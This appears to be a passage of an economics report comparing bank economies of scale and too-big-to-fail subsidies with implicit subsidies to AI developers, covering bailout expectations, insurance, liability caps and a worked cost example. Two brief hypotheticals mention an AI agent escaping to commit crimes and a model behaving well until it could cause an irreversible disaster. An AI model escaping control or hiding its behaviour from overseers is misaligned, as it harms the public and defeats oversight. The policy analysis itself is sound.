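Davies and Tracey (2014), in *Too Big to Be Efficient*, came to the opposite conclusion about large banks. Using a standard model that did not account for the subsidy, they found economies of scale. To remove the subsidy, they replaced the price that banks paid for debt with an estimate of what banks would have paid without an expected rescue, and the economies of scale disappeared. The same happened when they instead estimated the model using only banks that were unlikely to be too big to fail. Haldane, describing a 2012 draft, said the adjusted results for banks with more than $100 billion of assets suggested, if anything, diseconomies that grew with size.

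Hughes and Mester object that Davies and Tracey re-estimated the whole cost function with a higher, hypothetical price of debt but kept the costs that banks had recorded while paying the lower, actual price. A cost function assumes that a bank chose its inputs in response to the prices it faced, and no bank had faced the hypothetical price. Hughes and Mester had instead estimated their function with actual prices and then substituted the hypothetical ones.

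The objection is sound, but it does not by itself explain why the economies of scale disappeared. Suppose a small bank borrows $100 million at 4% and pays $4 million in interest, while a large bank borrows $1 billion at a subsidised 3% and pays $30 million. The large bank borrows ten times as much to produce ten times as much, so it has no economies of scale. If an economist raises its interest rate to 4% but leaves its interest cost at $30 million, it appears to have borrowed only $750 million. This makes the large bank look more efficient than it is, the opposite of what Davies and Tracey found. In a full model with several inputs, the error could go either way, so their first result is hard to interpret, but this objection alone does not justify dismissing it.

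The objection also does not apply to Davies and Tracey's other method, which left out the banks likely to receive a subsidy and did not need hypothetical prices. Hughes and Mester had carried out a similar test and still found economies of scale. A likely reason for the difference is that Davies and Tracey used a standard model, which does not account for managers' choice of risk. When Hughes and Mester used a standard model, they also found roughly constant returns to scale, even with subsidised banks in the data. Risk-taking may therefore have hidden some economies of scale in Davies and Tracey's results, as in the comparison of A with D.

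Hughes and Mester also question the data. Davies and Tracey did not have employee numbers, so they measured the price of labour as spending on staff divided by a bank's total assets. If a large bank needs fewer staff for each dollar of assets, its labour looks cheaper by this measure, even though the bank is actually more efficient. By Davies and Tracey's measure of the subsidy, 49% of banks with less than $100 billion of assets received one, while 13% of those with more than $2 trillion did not. Help from parent companies might explain some of the subsidies to smaller banks, but these figures suggest that the ratings do not cleanly separate too-big-to-fail banks from the rest.

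The crisis allows a rough check on the dispute because, by Haldane's figures, the subsidy to the largest banks was about ten times as high in 2009 as its pre-crisis average. Between 2007 and 2010, Hughes and Mester's scale measure rose from 1.34 to 1.43 for the largest American banks, but it rose about as much for the smallest, from 1.12 to 1.23. The growing subsidy therefore doesn't seem to have driven their estimates. It could still have been a reason for banks to grow, because a bank's owners benefit from cheap borrowing whether or not economists count it as efficiency. Siegert and Willison cite an estimate that American banks paid about $15 billion extra for mergers that took them past $100 billion of assets.

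Evidence from Europe is also mixed. *Are European banks too big* reports economies of scale at 103 listed banks between 2000 and 2011, especially at the biggest. But these gains came mainly from banks that focused on investment banking and had less capital to absorb losses, so some of the apparent efficiency may have come from risk-taking. In *Bank Size and Systemic Risk*, Ratnovski concludes that subsidies may make banks larger than is good for society, but that economies of scale at large banks cannot be ruled out. The case for economies of scale is stronger for small and medium-sized banks, because the prospect of a rescue does not plausibly explain their gains.

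### Whether size makes banks efficient

Even an accurate comparison of large and small banks may not show what would happen if a particular bank grew. Good managers can make a bank efficient and also attract the money that lets it expand, in which case efficiency causes size. Hughes and Mester found signs that management matters. Among listed banks in 2007, the quarter whose market values came closest to their estimated potential averaged 1.24 on the scale measure, compared with 1.13 for the quarter that fell furthest short.

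Blatter and Fuster (2022), in *Scale effects on efficiency and profitability in the Swiss banking sector*, studied differences in bank size that did not depend on management. Each of Switzerland's 24 cantonal banks does most of its lending in its home canton (region), so banks in populous cantons tend to be larger. A bank's managers in 2015 could not have influenced the canton's population in 1995. Blatter and Fuster used the 1995 population as what economists call an instrument. They predicted each bank's size from it, then tested whether the predicted size was related to efficiency.

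The study measured efficiency with the cost-to-income ratio, a bank's operating expenses divided by its operating income, so a lower ratio is better. The average for all banks in the main sample was about 54%. Between 2010 and 2019, doubling a cantonal bank's size lowered the ratio by about 2.3 percentage points and raised its annual profit by about 0.06% of its assets. Almost all cantonal banks have a guarantee from their canton, so smaller ones had public backing too.

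The effect on costs appeared only after Blatter and Fuster allowed for differences in the banks' business, such as how much mortgage lending they did. Between 1997 and 2006, they found no clear effect on costs. They also assumed that a canton's population affects its bank only through the bank's size. That could be wrong if, for example, populous cantons have better-educated workers, but adjusting for education hardly changed the results.

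There was little evidence that the gains continued at Switzerland's largest banks. From 2010 to 2019, the cost-to-income ratios of UBS and Credit Suisse were about 25 percentage points higher than those of the largest ordinary domestic banks. Adjusting for differences in their business reduced the gap to less than 2 points. But the adjustment depends on patterns among domestic banks also applying to two global ones, and Blatter and Fuster warn against relying on it too heavily.

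By contrast, Blatter and Fuster cite a study by the economist Kilian Huber, which found that banks in postwar Germany did not become more efficient or profitable after they grew. Whether growth makes a bank more efficient may therefore depend on the technology of the time, which would also fit the stronger results for Switzerland after 2010.

### Funding advantages since the financial crisis

After the crisis, governments required the largest banks to hold more capital and made plans to impose losses on creditors instead of taxpayers. Investors did not immediately stop expecting bailouts. In 2012, Haldane put the subsidy to the world's largest banks at more than $300 billion a year, far above its level before the crisis. But one study in Siegert and Willison's review found that by 2013 the largest American banks were paying slightly more on their bonds than other banks, although the difference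 was not statistically significant.

In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) used market prices to infer how likely investors thought a rescue was for the American banks that regulators consider most important to the global financial system. They found that this probability had fallen significantly since the financial crisis. After allowing for the risk of insolvency, the banks' costs of wholesale borrowing from large investors were about 170% higher than before the crisis. Creditors now appear to expect much larger losses if one of these banks gets into serious trouble.

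The funding subsidy depends on what creditors expect the government to do, so it can shrink without the banks becoming smaller. Estimates from 2007 or 2009 are a poor guide to its size today. It could also return. EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail*, which discusses an earlier draft of the same research, warns that governments have yet to show they will impose losses on creditors when the next very large bank nears failure.

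## Implicit subsidies to AI developers

Critics of the AI industry have used the word "bailout" for government contracts, a bill on building permits, and a possible rescue of a frontier developer, which none has yet needed. In each case, someone other than the developer may bear a cost. The developer's benefit is an implicit subsidy only if nobody has openly agreed to bear that cost.

### Four kinds of support

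Open state aid is help that a government gives under a published law, budget or contract. In an October 2025 letter, OpenAI urged the White House to offer the American AI industry such aid through grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans or loan guarantees, according to Blaze Media's *OpenAI wants to make its losses public property* (2026). Taxpayers can lose money on a loan guarantee, but legislators know they have made the promise and can estimate its cost.

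AI developers can get favourable finance from suppliers, which profit when the developers grow. Broadcom supplies chips for Anthropic and has backed deals in which a separate company borrows money, buys the chips and rents them to Anthropic. The first deal raised $35 billion and a second was worth $63 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). In the first deal, lenders protected by Broadcom's guarantee accepted 5.75% interest, while those without it, who had put in about $4.4 billion, received 8.5%, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating*. If the guarantee explained the whole difference in rates, it would save about $840 million a year on the other $30.6 billion. The true saving is lower because the unprotected lenders also rank behind the protected ones for repayment.

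Broadcom's shareholders carry that risk in return for chip sales, so the saving is not a subsidy from the public. It would become one if Broadcom's lenders expected the government to rescue Broadcom. Supplier finance can also make a rescue more likely by spreading losses. Horowitz reports in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that the International Monetary Fund counted 14 deals since 2023 that linked about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt to $1.4 trillion of promised revenue.

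An expected public rescue and uninsured harm are both implicit subsidies. A rescue would protect the developer's creditors, while uninsured harm falls on the victims or on whoever decides to help them.

A government can increase uninsured harm without spending anything. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer report in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that on 12 November 2026 the White House urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. They count this as a covert bailout, meaning help through looser rules instead of cash. The policy is public, but it provides no money for victims who could no longer sue, so their losses would still be an implicit subsidy.

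### The dispute over a federal backstop

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, endorsed a federal backstop for the company's borrowing, meaning a government promise to cover lenders' losses. She withdrew the remark within a day. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because the United States had at least five major frontier companies and others would replace one that failed. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated that the company would not need or seek a bailout, Quartz reported.

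Altman had also told the economist Tyler Cowen that the government would probably end up as the insurer of last resort, given the scale of AI's likely effects. He later explained that he meant catastrophes, such as a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, and not OpenAI's debts. On that reading, Altman was talking about uninsured harm, whereas Friar was talking about a rescue. A government could refuse to pay OpenAI's lenders and still have to pay for the damage from an attack.

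The economist Jason Furman has argued that AI companies are not like banks. A bank's depositors can all demand their money on the same day, and one bank's failure can quickly leave others unable to pay. If an AI developer failed, most of its customers could switch to a rival, and another company could buy its chips and model weights.

In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, the policy writer Anton Leicht adds political reasons to doubt that the American government would rescue AI developers. It rescued carmakers in 2008 and 2009 partly because they employed many people in politically important states, whereas OpenAI employs relatively few people, mostly in California. It rescued the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 because the armed forces needed it. AI companies could make a similar argument, but a crash severe enough to require a rescue would also make people doubt that AI was so valuable. AI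 is also unpopular, and a bailout would be even more unpopular.

But Leicht also explains why investors might not believe a refusal. OpenAI has signed large deals with American companies and foreign governments, which would all have a reason to lobby for it. Its failure could also end the boom in technology shares, and Leicht finds it hard to see how the rest of the industry would survive that. Sacks's argument works best if one developer fails because of its own mistakes. If investors abandoned all five developers at once, there might be none left to replace a failed one.

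Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested in a letter quoted by Quartz that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that the public would have to step in. Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Senate banking committee in June 2026 that a bailout was arguably already under way (*Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*). She pointed to OpenAI's more than $1 trillion of deals with chipmakers and other AI companies. If OpenAI's revenue fell short, it could fail to pay several companies that also depend on one another.

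The government's treatment of the chipmaker Nvidia is the most recent evidence. In November 2026, President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned. Nvidia's market value rose by nearly $1 trillion in a day, and the former labour secretary Robert Reich said the government had deemed Nvidia too big to fail, according to Common Dreams' *'Too Big to Fail'?* (2026). The intervention shows the administration cares a great deal about the company and its share price. It is weaker evidence that the government would pay an AI company's creditors, because reinstating Huang required no public money.

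Some politicians want to rule out a rescue in advance. Leading House Democrats drafted a resolution in October 2026 that would have Congress refuse extra money to companies facing collapse because of AI and help affected households instead, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. A resolution could not bind a later Congress in a crisis. A refusal would be more believable if the government also had a plan to keep a failed developer's essential services running while its shareholders and lenders took their losses. Common Dreams' *'Working People Will Pay a High Price'* describes a similar proposal from two campaign groups for the orderly liquidation of failed AI companies.

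### What lenders seem to expect

Published credit ratings and bond prices so far don't show that lenders expect a public rescue of a frontier developer. Kroll, a smaller rating agency, rated Anthropic BB+ in June 2026, one step below the investment grade that many pension funds and insurers require. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026) reports that bond managers expect similar ratings from the three main agencies because of the company's enormous spending commitments, and that some of the junior debt from its chip deals has traded at yields above 10%. Reports of these ratings discuss Broadcom's guarantee but don't mention any allowance for government help.

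Investors appear even more worried about some of the developers' suppliers. Horowitz, citing Reuters, reports that insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, cost about 13% of the insured amount per year. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, that price implies roughly a 22% chance of default each year. Lenders would not pay this much for protection if they were confident of a rescue.

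High interest rates do not rule out a smaller subsidy, since lenders might demand 12% instead of 10% if they thought a rescue was impossible. Economists cannot yet test for one with the methods they use for banks, because no agency has published ratings of a frontier developer with and without government support, and there are too few developers to compare large ones with small ones.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, received investment-grade ratings in 2026 despite making losses. Its $94 billion of cash and $66 billion of liabilities, reported in GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*, can explain the ratings without any expectation of a government rescue. The same article mentions a Financial Times report that two banks were lobbying the rating agencies to give Anthropic and OpenAI investment-grade ratings once they listed their shares. If the agencies do so, their published reasons will show whether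 they gave any weight to government support.

Any funding subsidy would probably be modest at present. Anthropic has raised most of its money from equity investors, who would gain little from a rescue that protected only lenders. If the expectation of a rescue cut the interest rate on the $98 billion of debt in the two Broadcom deals by half a percentage point, it would save about $490 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But the saving could grow quickly if developers borrowed more to pay for their computing contracts.

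### How to measure uninsured harm

The yearly value of uninsured harm from one kind of accident is:

uninsured harm = p × (L − I − A)

p is the yearly probability of the accident, L the loss it would cause, I the insurance payout, and A the assets victims could claim. If insurance and assets together exceed the loss, uninsured harm is zero. The amounts for different kinds of accident can be added as long as two are unlikely to happen in the same year.

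Suppose a developer has $1 billion of insurance, $99 billion of reachable assets and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. Its implicit subsidy, the expected harm it could not pay for, is $900 million a year. A start-up with the same risk but only $1 billion of insurance and assets combined would receive $999 million, so having 100 times the resources reduces the subsidy by only about a tenth. Wealth makes far more difference for a $50 billion accident with the same probability. The large developer could pay for all the damage, while the start-up would leave an expected $49 million a year unpaid.

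As a developer grows, it may become able to do more damage. The table starts with a developer that could pay $10 billion from insurance and assets, and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $50 billion loss. The expected harm it could not pay for is $40 million a year. Its output and the amount it could pay then both grow tenfold, while the probability of a loss stays the same.

| Possible loss after growth | Uninsured harm per year | Uninsured harm per unit of output, compared with before |
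|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | None | 0% |
| $250 billion | $150 million | 38% |
| $500 billion | $400 million | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $900 million | 225% |

When the possible loss grows fivefold, total uninsured harm rises but the subsidy per unit of output falls. The subsidy per unit rises only if the possible loss grows faster than the developer's ability to pay, or if an accident becomes more likely.

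The assets that victims could reach are hard to estimate. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic had $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. It raised most of another $107 billion in November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Trout thought in 2025 that a $20 billion claim could plausibly bankrupt Anthropic, which now seems very unlikely. But nearly $70 billion of the company's spending commitments fall due within a year, so its suppliers might compete with victims for the cash. Victims could also recover much less than Anthropic's market value of more than $1 trillion, because that value depends mostly on future profits that a disaster could destroy.

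The law also limits what victims can recover from developers. Trout doubts that courts would hold developers liable for many of the harms that could arise when large numbers of AI agents interact, because it would be difficult to prove who caused them. If a developer isn't held liable, victims can't recover anything from it, however wealthy it is.

### What Anthropic told investors about insurance

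Ahead of its stock market listing, Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 to inform potential investors about its business and finances. It devoted 93 of the 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, particularly if people misused it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. It also warned that an accident at another developer could damage the whole industry.

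Anthropic said that its existing insurance policies might not cover all the claims its models could cause. After a catastrophe, any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, might lack the money or expertise to provide suitable cover. Anthropic also said it might be unable to buy cover for some AI risks at a reasonable price, which could leave it with "potentially significant uninsured losses" (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

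The prospectus warns shareholders about those uninsured losses because Anthropic would have to pay them from its own money. They become an implicit subsidy only once that money runs out. The prospectus confirms that I in the formula may be small, but it does not estimate p or L. The finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that companies selling shares for the first time routinely list many risks.

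Other evidence supports the warning about insurance. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported that in October 2025, OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Setting this money aside doesn't reduce uninsured harm if it would have been available to victims anyway. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reported that by mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states. Trout adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the main ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

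### The price of a liability cap in nuclear power

Economists have tried to price uninsured harm in the nuclear industry. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited how much American nuclear companies must pay after an accident, because private insurers would cover only part of the possible damage. Operators now buy about $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the country's reactor owners contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Above that limit, Congress would decide how to compensate victims.

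Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the cap was worth about $22 million per reactor each year under rules adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes revised the estimate to about $2.3 million in 1998. For 100 reactors, the annual subsidy would be about $2.2 billion by the first estimate and $230 million by the second.

The tenfold difference came from the method of calculation, not from new evidence that reactors were safer. Insurers' prices provide some evidence about the smaller losses they cover, but the subsidy depends on losses above the cap. Economists have to infer how quickly accidents become rarer as they become more expensive, and a small change in that inference can greatly change the estimated subsidy.

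The same insurance price can be consistent with very different implicit subsidies, depending on how quickly accidents become rarer as they get larger. In a hypothetical example, insurers charge $1 million a year to cover the first $100 million of damage. If they add nothing for costs or profit, that price implies a 1% yearly chance of an accident at least that large. Liability stops at $1 billion, and the worst possible accident costs $10 billion. The expected harm above the cap is $2.3 million a year if an accident ten times as large is ten times as rare, but only $90,000 a year if it is a hundred times as rare.

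An estimate for AI would be even less certain. Engineers can study how a reactor's pumps and valves might fail, and nuclear insurers have decades of experience. Insurers have barely begun to cover AI catastrophes, so there is no comparable price to start from. A wide range would reflect this uncertainty better than a single figure.

### When insurance reduces harm

Requiring developers to buy insurance could turn part of the uninsured harm into an annual cost for them. But insurance can also make a company careless, because someone else will pay for an accident. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance but did not fund the research, asks when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. This can happen only if companies would otherwise take too little care and insurers can correct them.

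An uninsured start-up with $1 billion of assets and a 1% yearly chance of causing $20 billion of damage can lose no more than its assets. A $50 million precaution that halved the danger would therefore save it only $5 million a year. If the law required full insurance, the annual premium would be about $200 million before the insurer's costs, and the precaution would cut it to $100 million. The start-up would then take the precaution, as long as the insurer could verify it and adjust the price. Trout cites research on oil and gas drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve safety in this way.

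A company with more than $100 billion in cash already stands to lose the full $20 billion, so this reason for compulsory insurance hardly applies to the largest developers. Insurers could probably not cover much more than that for one company. Trout therefore looks for other reasons why developers may neglect catastrophic risks:

- The race for market share rewards products that customers can see are better, and preventing a very rare disaster seldom wins customers.
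- Safety research costs a lot at the start, and rivals can copy the results.
- One developer's disaster could turn the public against all of them, but each developer keeps the whole benefit of cutting its own costs.
- The developer that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

An insurer that covered all the main developers could help with each of these problems. It would gain from any safety research that reduced accidents among its customers, so the fact that competitors can copy such research would no longer be a reason to spend less on it. It could set the same minimum standards for every developer and charge careless ones higher premiums. Its staff, unlike a start-up's founders, would not need to win the race to keep their jobs.

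Nuclear power is Trout's main example. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators realised that one company's mistake could ruin them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share good practice. They also set up a mutual insurer, owned by its customers. Operators must belong to the institute to buy the insurer's policies, and the institute's inspections affect their premiums.

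However, another insurer already covered the operators' liability to the public before Three Mile Island, and it did not prevent the accident. Since 1975 the operators had also been jointly responsible for paying into the shared fund after a disaster, but this did not lead them to police one another. Trout infers that mutuals work better than ordinary insurers and that companies respond more to premiums they pay in advance than to payments they might owe after a disaster. The federal regulator's power to close a plant helped too. Because so much changed after 1979, it is difficult to know how much of the improvement came from insurance.

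Trout's preferred law would require insurance only for catastrophic risks and encourage developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. A developer could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurance company that it owns and that insures nobody else, because no outsider would then check the developer's work. Trout sees much less need for compulsory cover against small, frequent accidents, since customers notice those and a market for such insurance is already developing.

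Cyber insurance is a reason for caution. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, that market took about 20 years to mature and never developed ways to verify customers' security well enough to make them improve it. Trout also cites research showing that cyber insurers sometimes helped customers avoid liability by hiring lawyers who kept damaging information secret. Insurers tend to cope better with dangers they know about but cannot measure precisely than with dangers nobody has thought of, and frontier AI may pose many of both.

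A single mutual would also concentrate risk in a new way, because if it approved a faulty safety test, every developer might rely on that test at once. The developers would own the mutual and would share an interest in keeping premiums low whenever they doubted that a catastrophe was likely. Compulsory insurance therefore seems more promising as an addition to government supervision than as a replacement.

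### Liability and charges that rise with size

Liability insurance covers only harm for which someone can sue, so it gives insurers no reason to prevent other harm. Trout favours making developers strictly liable for a narrow set of catastrophes, so that they pay whether or not they were careless. Strict liability leaves less to dispute in court and makes preventing accidents a better way to save money than hiding them. But Trout would also cap developers' liability, which would leave an implicit subsidy for damage above the cap, as in nuclear power.

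A shared fund like the nuclear industry's could raise the amount available to victims. If five developers could each pay $100 billion, a $1 trillion disaster at one of them would leave $500 billion uncovered instead of $900 billion. If such a disaster had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected uncovered harm would fall from $900 million to $500 million a year. However, the fund might pay less than the developers had promised, because the disaster could wreck the other developers' businesses too.

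Governments could instead charge each developer an amount that rises with its size. A charge of 1% of revenue would have cost Anthropic about $170 million in the third quarter of 2026. This charge would raise money and slightly discourage growth, but a developer that halved its chance of causing a disaster would still pay the same amount. A charge equal to the developer's uninsured harm would reward it for lowering the risk, but regulators would need to estimate p and L, the two numbers they know least about.

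A practical charge could depend on a developer's size and on signs of danger that regulators can check, such as how many essential services depend on its models and how many AI agents it runs at once. Regulators already set extra capital requirements for the largest banks in a similar way, based on their size, their links to other institutions and how easily others could replace their services. A developer that passed independent tests of its safeguards could pay less.

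Larger developers should not always pay a higher rate. In the table above, the developer whose possible loss grew fivefold had less uninsured harm per unit of output than before, so a higher rate would penalise growth that had reduced the subsidy. A higher rate makes sense if possible losses grow faster than the developer's ability to pay. Sudden jumps in the rate would also give companies a reason to stay just below a threshold or move work into a separate company.

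### Harm that nobody could compensate

None of these payments could compensate for human extinction, and the threat of a lawsuit afterwards cannot deter anyone, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Investors also have no reason to charge a developer more for this risk since, as Zvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if its AI killed everyone.

The formula for uninsured harm also stops being useful for extinction, because the choice between a tax and a ban would depend on a probability that nobody can measure. Valuing each of the world's 8 billion lives at $10 million puts the loss from extinction at $80,000 trillion, before counting future generations. A one-in-a-million yearly chance would then justify a charge of $80 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. A one-in-ten-thousand chance would justify $8 trillion a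 year, which would amount to a ban.

Trout accepts that commercial insurers cannot cover extinction but argues that preventing smaller catastrophes should also make extinction less likely, to the extent that the same failures could cause both. For example, better controls on an AI agent that might escape and commit crimes could also stop a more capable agent from doing something worse. The argument is weaker for precautions that only limit the cost of smaller disasters. An insurer might reward a developer for helping customers restore their data quickly after an attack, but this would not help prevent extinction.

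Trout has also suggested that the government charge developers premiums for risks that private insurers cannot cover. For extinction risk, the premiums would in effect be a tax on danger, which the government could spend on safety. Nobody would need to be compensated afterwards, but the government would still face the problem of choosing the rate.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a developer's AI causes harm that a court can remedy, the court should add punitive damages for the uninsurable disaster that the same behaviour might have caused. If near misses of some kind are 10,000 times as common as a $10 trillion catastrophe, adding $1 billion to the damages for each near miss would make the developer's expected payments equal the expected loss from the catastrophe. This works only if near misses happen first and victims can trace them to the developer. If a model behaved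 well until it could cause an irreversible disaster, courts would have no earlier case to judge, so preventing that disaster would depend on rules about what developers may build and release.

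## A worked separation for AI developers

Economists could separate an AI developer's efficiency from its risk-taking and implicit subsidies using the methods they applied to banks. In an invented example, two developers sell the same AI service at the same quality. In one year, the small developer makes 10 units and records costs of $100 million, while the large one makes 40 units and records costs of $280 million.

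The average cost is $10 million per unit at the small developer and $7 million at the large one. The large developer therefore appears to save $3 million per unit, or 30%.

Dividing the percentage rise in output by the percentage rise in cost works only for small changes. Here it would give 300 ÷ 180 = 1.67, which is too high. For a fourfold difference in size, it is better to use logarithms, which treat growth as a long series of small, equal steps:

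scale measure = ln(40 ÷ 10) ÷ ln(280 ÷ 100) = 1.35

At 1.35, each extra 1% of output adds about 0.74% to cost.

### Correcting for subsidy and risk

Suppose the large developer has borrowed $400 million, and its lenders charge one percentage point less because they expect a government rescue. Paying the full rate would add $4 million a year to its costs. This is an upper limit, because the developer could borrow less at the higher rate. Nobody expects the government to rescue the small developer, so its costs stay the same.

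The large developer also takes more risk, with a 0.2% chance of causing a serious accident each year compared with 0.1% at the small one. Extra safety work would halve the large developer's risk and cost $10 million a year. Adding that $10 million to its annual costs gives the cost of its output at the small developer's level of risk. Hughes and Mester compared large and small banks in this way.

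An accident could do more damage than either developer could pay for. Suppose the loss beyond insurance and assets would be $2 billion at the small developer and $20 billion at the large one. With a 0.1% chance of an accident each year, the expected uninsured harm is $2 million a year at the small developer and $20 million at the large one.

| Costs included | Small developer | Large developer | Large developer's saving per unit | Scale measure |
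|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded costs | $100 million | $280 million | 30% | 1.35 |
| Plus the full interest rate | $100 million | $284 million | 29% | 1.33 |
| Plus the missing safety work | $100 million | $294 million | 26% | 1.29 |
| Plus uninsured harm | $102 million | $314 million | 23% | 1.23 |

The average cost is now $10.20 million per unit at the small developer and $7.85 million at the large one. Of the original $3 million saving, $0.65 million came from subsidy and risk and $2.35 million from real efficiency.

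Counting uninsured harm can make the large developer look better. If an accident at either developer would leave $20 billion uncovered, the small developer's average cost would rise to $12 million, because it would spread the same expected harm over fewer units. The large developer's saving would then be 35%, which is more than the saving calculated from recorded costs alone.

### Counting the same danger twice

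An economist could count the large developer's extra risk either as the safety work it skipped or as the resulting harm. Adding both in full would count the same risk twice.

At the large developer's actual 0.2% chance of an accident, its expected uninsured harm is $40 million a year. The $10 million of safety work would prevent half of that harm. Adding both amounts in full to the $284 million would give a total of $334 million and reduce the saving to 18%, but that total would include the cost of the safety work without its benefit.

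The large developer's total cost to society depends on whether it does the work. If it does, it pays $10 million and leaves $20 million of expected harm, for a total of $314 million. If it doesn't, it leaves $40 million of expected harm, for a total of $324 million. The lower total is the better measure of economies of scale, because it lets the two developers be compared at the same risk of an accident. The higher total is what the large developer costs society as it now operates. Society loses the difference of $10 million a year because the developer skips work that would be worth doing.

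The borrowing correction can overlap with the safety correction too. Suppose the large developer's lenders would lose everything they had lent it if an accident happened and nobody rescued them. At a 0.2% chance of an accident, they would charge an extra 0.2 percentage points for that risk, which accounts for $0.8 million of the $4 million borrowing correction. The safety work would halve that $0.8 million, so the borrowing correction should fall to $3.6 million. The change is small here, but it would matter for a developer with much more debt.

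### The loss that would erase the advantage

The large developer's advantage disappears when its average cost reaches $10.20 million, or $408 million for 40 units. Its total before uninsured harm is $294 million, so the expected uninsured harm would have to be $114 million a year. At a 0.1% chance of an accident, the uninsured loss would have to be $114 billion.

That is 5.7 times the $20 billion in the example. The other corrections would have to be off by a much larger factor to have the same effect. The borrowing subsidy would have to be $98 million instead of $4 million, or the safety work would have to cost $104 million instead of $10 million. A 5.7-fold error in the loss is easy to imagine, since two estimates of the nuclear industry's subsidy differed by a factor of ten.

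The break-even point also depends on the chance of an accident. With the other assumptions unchanged, the large developer keeps its advantage as long as:

its uninsured harm < $106 million + 4 × the small developer's uninsured harm

| Yearly chance of an accident at each developer | Uninsured loss at which the large developer's advantage disappears |
|---|---|
| 1% | $18.6 billion |
| 0.1% | $114 billion |
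| 0.01% | $1.07 trillion |

If the chance is 1%, the original $20 billion loss is enough to make the large developer more expensive. So whether it has an advantage depends mostly on the size and probability of a disaster, which are the hardest numbers to estimate. An economist who made the double-counting error would use 0.2% instead of 0.1% and calculate a break-even loss of only $57 billion.

### What data exist for each step

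Company accounts are the best source for recorded costs. Anthropic made its finances public in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. OpenAI has not published its accounts, but the journalist Ed Zitron obtained audited figures. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026), he reported costs of $12.5 billion in 2024 and $34 billion in 2025.

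Accounts leave out part of the cost of raising money. Suppose two developers each buy $100 million of chips. One borrows the money at 8% and records $8 million of interest a year. The other sells shares and records no financing cost, although its shareholders also expect a return. Hughes and Mester criticise bank studies that ignored equity capital, because this omission makes a bank with more debt look less efficient than an otherwise identical bank with more equity. Economists can correct for this by adding the return that shareholders require, which they can estimate from share prices. Anthropic has had a share price since it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026.

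To correct for cheap borrowing, economists need to know how much a developer owes, what interest it pays and what it would pay if nobody expected a rescue. Developers lack the paired ratings that some banks have, so economists would have to compare the yields on a developer's bonds with the yields on bonds from companies in similar financial health that no government would rescue. This will be easier once developers issue more bonds. Dario Amodei has said Anthropic hopes to earn an investment-grade rating and would like to use debt at some point, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

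The most useful number for safety work would be how much another $10 million reduces the chance of an accident. Anthropic's figure of 6% of research compute for safety work comes from a single week and measures only spending. Outsiders cannot work out the effect on accident risk from the accounts either. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

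The amount a developer could pay after an accident is easier to estimate than the chance of an accident or the size of the loss, because the developer's accounts show how much cash it holds. The other two estimates have to come from risk assessments, which so far describe risk in words instead of probabilities.

In its February 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as very low. METR reviewed this part of the report and agreed with the rating, but only because of later evidence. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, which included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Even a well-supported rating of "very low" could mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a hundred thousand to another. In the worked example, that difference would change the break-even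 loss by a factor of nearly a hundred.

### Too few developers to compare

Hughes and Mester had accounts for hundreds of banks, but they still limited their model to five kinds of output because each one added dozens of quantities to estimate. Economists could not estimate such a model with data from only a handful of frontier developers.

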